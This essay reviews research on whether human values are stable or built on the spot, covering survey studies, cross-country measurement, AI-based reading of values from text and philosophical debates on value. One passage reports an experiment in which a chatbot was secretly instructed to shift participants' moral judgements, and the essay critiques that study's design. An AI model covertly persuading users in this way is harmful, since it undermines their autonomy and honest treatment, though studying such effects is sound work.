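L is the lasting part's share of the variation in answers, and s is the correlation of the lasting part from one year to the next. The one-year and twelve-year figures give L ≈ 0.54 and s ≈ 0.98. The model predicts a correlation of 0.51 after three years, close to the observed figure. With these values, the lasting part still correlates about 0.8 with itself after twelve years, but nearly half the variation in any one survey is temporary. The temporary part includes misread questions and passing moods as well as any answers people made up on the spot, and the correlations don't distinguish between them.

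Researchers also correlate each person's ranking of values at two times. In the Dutch study, the correlation averaged 0.61 over twelve years, with a quarter of people below 0.47. These figures overstate how well individuals keep their own priorities, because even two strangers' rankings tend to agree. Most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, teenagers' profiles had an average stability of 0.66, but only 0.45 for the part that distinguished them from the typical profile.

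Other studies broadly agree that values are lasting but can change. Jin (2010), in *Stability and change in values*, pooled earlier long-term studies and concluded that differences between people's values are fairly stable. According to *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, the rank-order stability of ethics-relevant values over three years was nearly as high as that of personality traits. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed two long-running German surveys and found that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than before adulthood. In the Dutch study, the youngest generation changed most, with a twelve-year correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.47 for the baby boomers.

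People's values also tend to change in an orderly way. *The Structure of Value Change* reports four studies in which values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle moved in opposite directions, while compatible values moved together. Random answers would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

The long-term studies rule out the idea that people invent their values arbitrarily, but they don't establish that people store them. Someone who has kept the same job, friends and religion for twelve years could construct the same answer from those circumstances each time they are asked.

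### When scores from two countries can be compared

A questionnaire may measure something stable within one country and still mislead when researchers compare countries. Statisticians treat each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The *loading* is how strongly a question reflects the value behind it. The *intercept* is the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the value. Suppose people in two countries care equally about conformity, at a level of 3, and the loading is 1 in both. In one country's language, "never to annoy anyone" sounds milder, so people there rate their agreement half a point higher. Their average answer is 3.5 instead of 3, and they seem more conformist than they are.

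*Measurement invariance* means that the questions work in the same way in every group. It has three levels, each including the one before.

| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which value | The general structure |
| Metric | The loadings | How values correlate with age, attitudes and so on |
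| Scalar | The intercepts | Average scores |

In *Bringing values back in*, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) tested the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire on 39,596 people in 20 countries. They could separate only seven values, because power merged with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. With a few adjustments, these seven passed the configural and metric tests but failed the scalar one. On a common measure of fit, where 0.90 or more is acceptable, the model scored 0.91 when loadings had to be equal across countries and 0.82 when intercepts also had to be equal.

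Researchers can still sometimes compare a few countries. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues' model fitted well once they allowed the intercepts of five questions to differ. Spaniards gave security 0.91 points more importance than Danes did, and Danes gave hedonism 0.40 points more than Spaniards did. How strongly values conflicted also varied across the 20 countries, so people in some societies may find it easier to pursue both achievement and benevolence.

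The newer 57-item questionnaire gave similar results in the 49 cultural groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch studied. Three of the four broad categories of values passed the configural and metric tests. The fourth, self-enhancement, failed both at first. After the researchers adjusted the model, it passed the configural test and narrowly failed the metric test. None of the four passed the scalar test. Some values were also hard to measure within a single country. The three questions on humility had an average reliability of 0.47, where 1 means perfectly consistent answers, and they reached the usual minimum of 0.60 in only four cultural groups.

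The strict scalar test requires exactly equal intercepts, which is hard to achieve across 49 groups and 32 language versions. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* examined nineteen values in eight countries. Ten passed the exact test, and all nineteen passed a version that tolerates small differences. A recent review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, accepts comparisons of average scores for every larger group of values except openness to change. It advises against such comparisons for the main questionnaire on moral foundations.

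Metric invariance is some evidence that people in different countries understand the questions in the same way. It doesn't show that they had answers before they were asked, since the data would also be invariant if people everywhere constructed their answers by the same method.

### How well value scores predict behaviour

If values exist outside the questionnaire, they should affect what people do. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (2024) pooled four datasets covering 176,216 people in 78 countries. People with more concern for others, including those who gave more importance to socially focused values, generally reported more helpful behaviour and less harmful behaviour. This held in most countries. People with stronger self-focused values reported more of both, though the link to helping varied a lot between countries. Concern for others consistently had larger effects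 than self-focused values.

Some values are more closely linked to behaviour than others. In 2003 Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz reported strong relations between values and matching behaviour for stimulation and tradition, but only marginal ones for benevolence, security, conformity and achievement. They suggested that social pressure explains the difference. Almost everyone helps a friend who has moved house, whether or not they rate helping highly, so helping is weak evidence of what a person values. Much of this research also relies on people's reports of their own behaviour, and someone who likes to appear helpful may exaggerate both how much they value helping and how often they do it.

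Weak links to single acts are compatible with stable values, because many other things affect any one act. Suppose a value score correlates 0.2 with each of 20 acts, and the acts correlate 0.1 with one another. The score's correlation with the total of all 20 acts is

20 × 0.2 / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.1) = 0.53

We might therefore learn little from a questionnaire about whether the nurse takes a particular job, but a good deal about how she treats her family over several years.

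*Perceived significant others' values* describes the link between values and reported behaviour as "far from stable", because the immediate situation and the wider culture can strengthen or weaken it. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which the values active at the moment of choosing best predicted the choice. This fits Oyserman's point that a value needs something to bring it to mind.

### Reading values from a person's writing

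Another way to avoid influencing the answer is to use what people wrote before any researcher asked. Older programs counted words from a list, so a blogger who often wrote "success" scored highly on achievement. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, use language models instead. One model breaks a text into short statements, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights". A second model judges whether each statement is relevant to a given value and estimates the probability that it supports or opposes the value. The statement's score is

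probability of support − probability of opposition

and a person's score for the value is the average over all the relevant statements.

The second model was right about relevance 90% of the time and about support or opposition 91.5% of the time, on 200 test statements associated with known values. Ye and colleagues then applied the method to 791 blogs. They report that 86.6% of the individual judgements agreed with the blogger's overall score, and treat this as evidence of stability. Some of this agreement is automatic, because each judgement contributes to the overall score. If nearly all bloggers write approvingly of kindness, most judgements about kindness would also agree with another blogger's score. Comparing each blogger's early posts with their later ones, and with other people's, would be a better test.

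The scores barely agreed with those from an established word-counting method, with correlations of 0.04, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.09 for the four larger groups of values. With 791 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.07 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only the last one clearly does. Ye and colleagues take the fact that all four are positive as support for their method and blame the word lists for the weak agreement. For example, the word list counted one blogger's mention of picking up money towards power. That criticism is fair, but comparison with a poor measure can't show that the new one is good.

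They did not compare the scores with the bloggers' questionnaire answers. Yun and colleagues did make that comparison for a chatbot they tested for a month, and its account of people's values matched those people's answers only moderately.

Agreement with human readers is also limited. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, trained models on 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, which people had labelled with Schwartz's nineteen values. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the human labels that it finds. A model that finds half the sentences expressing a value, and is right a quarter of the time when it reports one, scores

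2 × 0.5 × 0.25 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.33

The best combination of models also averaged 0.33 across the nineteen values. The score for detecting whether a sentence expressed any value was about 0.73, but a program that always answered "yes" would score about 0.67, because roughly half the sentences did express one. Yeste and Rosso used only models that can run on a single consumer graphics card, and the largest current models may do better. The task itself is also difficult, because readers often need the surrounding text to tell which value a sentence expresses.

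Perfect agreement with human readers would show only that a model's labels match theirs, not that the labels capture the writer's values. A politician may write about security because voters worry about it, and a blogger may write about kindness to seem kind. Agreement with a questionnaire would be better evidence, but the wish to look good could affect both the writing and the answers. The most convincing evidence would be a match between the values in what someone wrote for their own reasons and their answers to a questionnaire years later, especially if both also predicted what the person did.

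### Conversations that shift the answers

Experimenters can also try to change people's values and see how long the change lasts. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 such experiments, which found small to medium effects on people's reported priorities. One 30-minute session had an effect that researchers could still detect four weeks later. Those experiments targeted particular values, for example by asking people to think of reasons for them.

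The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested in 2026 had no such target, yet they briefly shifted the values people reported. Participants gave advice on three dilemmas, with a chatbot's help only on the second. In one dilemma, much like the nurse's, a person has to choose between a better job in another city and staying with a partner. After each dilemma, participants answered a different set of 19 questions from Schwartz's questionnaire, so they couldn't simply repeat earlier answers.

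The shift towards personal values, relative to people who had read a fixed text, was less than half a point on the six-point scale. It had almost disappeared after the third dilemma, in a session that typically took about half an hour. Ratings for concern for others hardly fell, and looked lower mainly because the researchers subtracted each person's average. The conversations took a few minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time spent on the dilemma may have contributed to the shift.

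This shift was brief but orderly, since at least 99% of the average change was a turn in one direction around Schwartz's circle. Orderly change is therefore not enough to show lasting change, which weakens the evidence from *The Structure of Value Change*.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reached a more alarming conclusion in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Fifty-three people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Forty-seven participants returned after 14 to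 16 days.

| Scenarios | Average before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and many would have moved that way without it. Someone who gives a rating of 8 partly by chance will probably give a lower one next time. The average for the neutral scenarios doesn't rule this out by itself, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones can offset each other. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have avoided the problem.

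They also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants rated both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them, so asking participants whether they noticed would have been a better check.

The study by Teng and colleagues refers to moral values in its title, but participants rated the same scenarios they had discussed. Someone who has heard a good excuse for the manager may judge that case more leniently for months and still care just as much about fairness. The effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers was small and inconsistent, which also suggests a narrow change. Rahman and colleagues also distinguish between a changed verdict and a changed priority.

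### What would settle the dispute

The clearest evidence that people construct their values when asked about them would be preference reversals in values they say they hold dear. Researchers could ask the same people, on the same day, to rate family and achievement, choose between them, and divide a sum of money between a family visit and a training course. If the ranking reversed, and researchers could predict the direction from the question's format, it would be hard to argue that people were only reporting a ranking they already had.

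The view that people have stored values would gain support if a person's ranking of values stayed the same in every format, returned after a conversation had disturbed it, and matched what the person had written years earlier. Giving people two equivalent questionnaires an hour apart, and two more a year apart, would show how much of the temporary half of their answers is random error. Random error would lower the correlation between answers equally over an hour and over a year, whereas moods and passing concerns would mostly lower the one-year correlation.

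The present evidence fits a mixed view better than either extreme. People seem to keep broad priorities for years and to build particular answers from those priorities and whatever is on their minds. This could explain why a general ranking recovered within half an hour of a neutral conversation, while a verdict on one case, once argued through, lasted for two weeks. The two experiments cannot confirm this explanation because they differ in too many other ways. For example, only one of the chatbots was trying to persuade.

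A mixed view could also explain almost any result after the fact, so its supporters need to predict which answers will be stable. They could reasonably predict that the format of a question matters less the more often someone has acted on the value being measured. The nurse should then rank her father above her career however a researcher asks. The extra pay she would want for a longer commute, which she may never have thought about, should depend much more on the wording.

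## Whether facts about valuing settle what is worth valuing

If the nurse ranked her father above her career in every questionnaire, and a model predicted each of her choices, researchers would know what she values, but not whether she is right to value it. Some philosophers think that no discovery about people's minds could settle this. Others think the answer can only depend on what people would value if they knew enough.

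### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morality start with claims about what *is* the case and slip, without explanation, into claims about what *ought* to be. A common reconstruction of the point runs like this:

1. Premises that are only about what is the case can't prove a conclusion about what ought to be.
2. A model of someone's values contains only claims about what is the case, such as what the person chooses, feels or rates highly.
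3. Therefore the model alone can't prove anything about what the person ought to value.

Step 1 has trivial exceptions, as Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960. If tea is popular in England, it follows that either tea is popular in England or everyone ought to learn the clarinet, but nobody can learn what to do from this. We can get from a model of what people value to a conclusion about what they ought to do by adding a premise, such as that people ought to protect what they value, but the model can't justify that premise. Predictions of which bargains people would accept, and votes on which of two values is wiser, also need a premise that they can't justify.

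Defining "good" in psychological terms would remove the need for an extra premise. G. E. Moore's *open question argument*, from *Principia Ethica* (1903), is meant to rule out such definitions. One he considered was that "good" means what we desire to desire.

1. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", anyone who understood the words would know at once that what we desire to desire is good, just as they know that bachelors are unmarried.
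2. People who understand the words can still wonder. Someone brought up to despise rest may want to want nothing but work, and ask whether that is good.
3. Therefore the two expressions don't mean the same.

Even if this is right, the two expressions could refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do, though people once wondered whether water was H₂O. A definition can also be correct without being obvious. Mathematicians used the word "continuous" long before they had the modern definition, and an early user could have understood the word and doubted the definition. Moore's argument therefore doesn't refute psychological theories of value, but it does mean their supporters need more than a definition that sounds right.

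### A smoker with a false belief

De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health. De Font-Reaulx's formula for instrumental value can show the effect of correcting that belief. Suppose smoking itself is worth 30 to him and a serious illness is worth −200. He thinks smoking raises his risk of illness by 1 percentage point, so its total value to him is 30 − 200 × 0.01 = 28. If the true increase is 20 points, the total is 30 − 200 × 0.20 = −10, and he would stop.

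*Idealisation* means replacing someone's actual attitudes with those they would have under better conditions. It is appealing here because it corrects the smoker by his own standards. He already dislikes illness, so nobody has to persuade him that health matters. We still have to assume that his informed judgement has more authority than his uninformed one, but few people would dispute that in this case.

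It is less clear what idealisation can do for intrinsic values. De Font-Reaulx cites a passage in which Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man exercises for his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can't give any reason for hating pain. Better information could show him that exercise doesn't improve his health, but it is hard to see what information could correct his hatred of pain. Likewise, if smoking itself were worth 50 to the smoker, he would continue with full knowledge of the risks, because the total value would be 10, and this would not be a mistake under the formula.

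### Lewis's dispositional theory

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, the philosopher David Lewis (1999) defines values as exactly those things that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He notes that this definition raises five questions. Nolan (2021) sets out several of Lewis's answers in *What Would Lewis Do?*

| Question | Lewis's answer |
|---|---|
| What is valuing? | Desiring to desire something |
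| What kind of thing can be a value? | Anything a person can desire |
| Which conditions are ideal? | Those in which a person is imaginatively acquainted with the thing |
| Who are "we"? | People who share the speaker's dispositions, which could in the extreme case be the speaker alone |
| What kind of truth is the definition? | True because of what "value" means, though not obviously so |

An addict who wants not to want a drug doesn't value it in this sense. Imaginative acquaintance takes more than knowing facts. To find out whether friendship is a value, people would have to thoroughly imagine what it is like to have friends, and see whether they then wanted to want friendship.

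Lewis saw it as an advantage that the theory requires nothing beyond people and their psychology. It also explains why values tend to motivate people, since someone who wants to desire a thing often does desire it. But suppose everyone had been born disposed to value cruelty. Lewis can say that cruelty still wouldn't have been a value, if "we" means people as they actually are. Those other people, though, could apply the same definition to themselves and conclude that cruelty was a value. Lewis admitted that this comes "too close for comfort". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)*, he hoped that people have enough in common to share a more or less fixed set of values.

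Lewis also claimed that people investigating values ignore the possibility that values differ from what they are disposed to value, and that they are right to ignore it because there is no such possibility. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts that people ignore it. Someone may care a lot about a spotless home and still doubt that spotlessness is worth much. Lewis could reply that this person doesn't want to care so much, or would stop caring under ideal conditions. He asked critics for a detailed story in which something is a value although we are not disposed to value it, and Svavarsdóttir thinks theology can supply one. A believer might hold that God made humility good but left people unable to appreciate it. If this story makes sense, even if it is false, "value" doesn't ordinarily mean what Lewis said. Svavarsdóttir suggests that his supporters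 could instead defend the theory as a proposal to improve the concept.

The theory also leaves duties largely unexplained. If people ought to keep a promise even when breaking it would produce more of what they value, a definition of value doesn't explain why. Nolan's solution, based partly on two letters Lewis wrote in 1991, is that some values are about oneself. Someone who values *being* loyal, and not just the total amount of loyalty in the world, may refuse to betray one friend even if doing so would prevent two other betrayals.

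### What a simulation could add

If values depend on what people would want under certain conditions, a computational model could in principle work this out by correcting a person's false beliefs and tracing the consequences further than the person could. Pollock's *Evaluative Cognition* shows why a model would have to calculate most values rather than look them up. A complete preference ranking over the combinations of just 150 things a person cares about would have more entries than the universe has elementary particles. Storing a number for each thing and adding the numbers takes about 300 entries, plus a few for combinations that interact, such as ice cream straight after a dill pickle. Pollock defines value as whatever such assessments measure, and leaves the nature of value to metaphysicians.

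Someone has to specify the conditions for a simulation. The next table applies de Font-Reaulx's formula to the smoker, with invented numbers. For simplicity, it covers what he would want, not what he would want to want.

| Conditions | Smoking itself | Illness | Added risk | Total value of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As he is now | 30 | −200 | 1% | 28 |
| Knows the true risk | 30 | −200 | 20% | −10 |
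| Knows the risk and vividly imagines the illness | 30 | −400 | 20% | −50 |
| Knows the risk and vividly imagines both the illness and the pleasure | 90 | −400 | 20% | 10 |

The second and fourth rows both describe a well-informed person, but he stops smoking in one and continues in the other. Lewis's criterion favours the fourth, while someone who thinks that vivid images distort people's judgement of risk would prefer the second. Experiments could test whether each prediction is accurate, for example by giving real smokers the figures or the images, but they couldn't determine which prediction should guide what the man does. He can't settle this by saying which conditions he trusts, because his answer may also depend on the conditions in which he gives it. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly concluded that telling values from mistakes requires normative assumptions that can't be inferred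 from behaviour.

Even a correct simulation might not give people what they wanted. Svavarsdóttir imagines an oracle that announces whether something is valuable. If people ask only to get the right answer, they should welcome the oracle. But if they ask in order to think and feel their way through the question, the oracle spoils that process, like someone who names the murderer when you are on page one of a thriller. She recommends that supporters of the dispositional theory understand the question in this second way. That is plausible for a question like the nurse's, where working out the answer may be part of caring for her father, but less so for the smoker's, because the smoker probably just wants the answer.

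### Learning where a moral judgement came from

The psychologist Joshua Greene has proposed another way for science to correct values. If we learn what produces a moral judgement, we may have reason to trust it less.

Greene's main examples are the trolley cases, in which most people would divert the trolley to save five lives but would not push someone in front of it. Greene's *dual-process theory* attributes the refusal to push to quick emotional responses and the approval of diverting to slower, deliberate reasoning. The refusal is characteristic of *deontological* theories, which are based on duties and rights, and the approval is characteristic of *consequentialist* theories, which judge actions by their results. Dale and Gawronski write in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists reject the dual-process theory on empirical grounds. Supporters can point to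 an experiment in which a distracting task slowed consequentialist judgements but not deontological ones. However, the theory also predicts that the task would make consequentialist judgements less common, and it did not.

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, reconstructs the best version of the argument from this theory to a moral conclusion, which he attributes to Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer:

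1. The emotional responses behind deontological judgements depend on whether a harm is "up close and personal".
2. Whether a harm is up close and personal makes no moral difference.
3. Therefore these responses depend on something morally irrelevant.
4. Therefore we should distrust deontological judgements, but not consequentialist ones.

Berker objects that the argument's force comes from step 2, which is a moral claim and not a finding from brain scans. The argument is just as convincing without the word "emotional". He also denies that step 4 follows, because consequentialist judgements may have faults of their own. For example, they may ignore that a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another for a loss.

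Berker thinks arguments that do rely on facts about the brain are much worse. We would need to know the right answers already to call emotional responses unreliable shortcuts, and in ethics those answers are in dispute. Pointing out that evolution shaped the responses doesn't help either, because it presumably shaped consequentialist judgements too. If the brain area that is active when people make a certain logical error were also active when they judge that killing babies is wrong, nobody would abandon that judgement on those grounds. Berker allows that brain research can suggest where to look for a confusion. The argument that it is a confusion would not then depend on the research, just as a proof doesn't depend on the word of a friend who suggested a theorem to try.

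Greene (2010), in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, a reply he described as a work in progress, agrees that science alone can't establish a moral conclusion, but argues that it can help us reach one. For example, research shows that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions. Together with the moral premise that juries should ignore race, this implies that some verdicts in death-penalty cases are unfair. The premise didn't come from science, but without the research we wouldn't know that the verdicts were unfair.

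The jury example works because almost everyone accepts its moral premise. Berker grants that harming someone with bare hands is no worse in itself than harming them from a distance, but he doubts that deontological judgements depend on so crude a distinction. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant turntable in a trolley's path. Pushing the turntable swings them to safety but crushes a bystander. The harm is close and personal, yet Kamm thinks the push is permissible.

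This part of the dispute is about step 1, which experiments can test. Greene and colleagues later found that people object most when someone intends the harm and causes it through *personal force*, meaning they push the victim with their own muscles. Doubts about whether the push would save the five explained only about 10% of the difference between the two standard trolley cases. Personal force seems morally irrelevant, but many people think intention matters, so step 2 is harder to accept when the two are combined. These findings came from asking people for their judgements, not from brain scans, and Greene himself calls the relevance of neuroscience "rather indirect". Berker is therefore right about brain scans, but his argument doesn't show that psychology is irrelevant to ethics.

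Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, also argues that we should rely more on deliberate reasoning when problems are unfamiliar. Automatic responses come from evolution, culture and personal experience, and it would be a miracle if they worked well on problems that none of these had prepared us for. This argument doesn't require a list of irrelevant factors. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, connects the inflexibility of intuitions with model-free learning, the kind that keeps a rat pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

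This is a good reason for caution about intuitions in new situations, but a weaker reason to prefer consequentialism. We can call the rat's behaviour a mistake because we know it has lost interest in the food. We need a similar standard to call the refusal to push a mistake, and defenders of duties reject the obvious one, the number of lives saved. Deliberate reasoning also has to start from something a person already cares about. If those concerns came from evolution and culture, they may suit new problems no better than the intuitions do.

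### Values that nobody might endorse

*Realists* about value hold that some things are worth valuing whatever anyone thinks of them, just as a sum has a correct answer even if everyone gets it wrong. On this view, people could value the wrong things even if they were fully informed, consistent and imaginative.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his pain as other people do, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt just as much when it comes. A utility function can represent his preferences consistently by giving pain on future Tuesdays a weight of zero. Most people still think he is making a mistake. Realists can explain why by saying that agony is bad on any day and that he fails to see it.

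Realists don't have to hold that every value has its source in the valued object. *Value realism and idiosyncrasy* quotes Thomas Nagel, a realist about many values, who thought one would have to be "dotty" to believe this about purely personal values. The value of finishing a stamp collection, for example, presumably comes from the collector's interest in it.

For a realist, cognitive science is to ethics roughly what the study of eyesight is to astronomy. It can show when people are likely to judge wrongly, for example because they are tired or prejudiced. It can also show that a thousand people who agree may have learned their opinion from one source, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. But a complete theory of how people value things wouldn't establish what is worth valuing, just as a complete theory of the eye wouldn't establish how many planets there are.

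Realists also need to explain how people could detect values. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution makes this hard. Parents who care for their children leave more descendants whether or not children are worth caring for. If evolution shaped our values without regard to the truth about value, it would be a coincidence if they were correct. Mathematics seems to escape this problem, because someone who sees three lions enter a cave and two leave is safer for knowing that one is still inside. Some realists reply that survival is generally good, so evolution pushed people roughly towards the truth. Street can answer that this reply relies on a value judgement of the kind in question. Berker isn't convinced by Street's argument, but notes that it is more careful than a simple appeal to evolutionary history. It combines one premise from biology with several from philosophy.

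### Values that depend on a point of view

Street's own position is a form of *constructivism*, which holds that things are valuable only from the standpoint of creatures who already value things. On this view, something is worth valuing for a person if its value follows from the person's other values and the facts. People can still be wrong about what is valuable, as the smoker is, because his concern for his health and the true risk together count against smoking.

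Street accepts that a perfectly consistent version of Parfit's man would have no reason to avoid agony on Tuesday. She thinks this seems absurd mainly because we imagine someone like ourselves, when a person who really had such values would be very strange. Her conclusion is easier to accept for a man who harms only himself than for a consistent torturer, who might likewise have no reason to stop. Constructivists in Kant's tradition, such as Christine Korsgaard, try to avoid this result. They argue that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to valuing humanity in themselves and in others, which would make the torturer inconsistent.

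The two versions give cognitive science different roles. In Korsgaard's, the basic values follow from what it is to act for reasons, so research on particular people mainly helps to apply them. In Street's, a person's existing values are part of what makes something valuable for that person, so an accurate model of them would be evidence about what is valuable for that person, not just about what they believe is valuable. On this view, a program that worked out what a person's values imply would be answering some ethical questions.

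Street's version also helps with the choice of ideal conditions, because it bases the choice on the person's own standards. If the smoker generally distrusts decisions he makes under the influence of vivid images, the second row of the table has more authority for him than the fourth. But people's standards can conflict or give no answer. The nurse may believe both that she thinks most clearly away from her father and that she understands what he needs only when she is with him. Modelling her values from one of these beliefs could imply that she should take the job, and from the other that she should stay. Unless something else she values favours one of the beliefs, a constructivist like Street would have to say that no further fact settles which is right.
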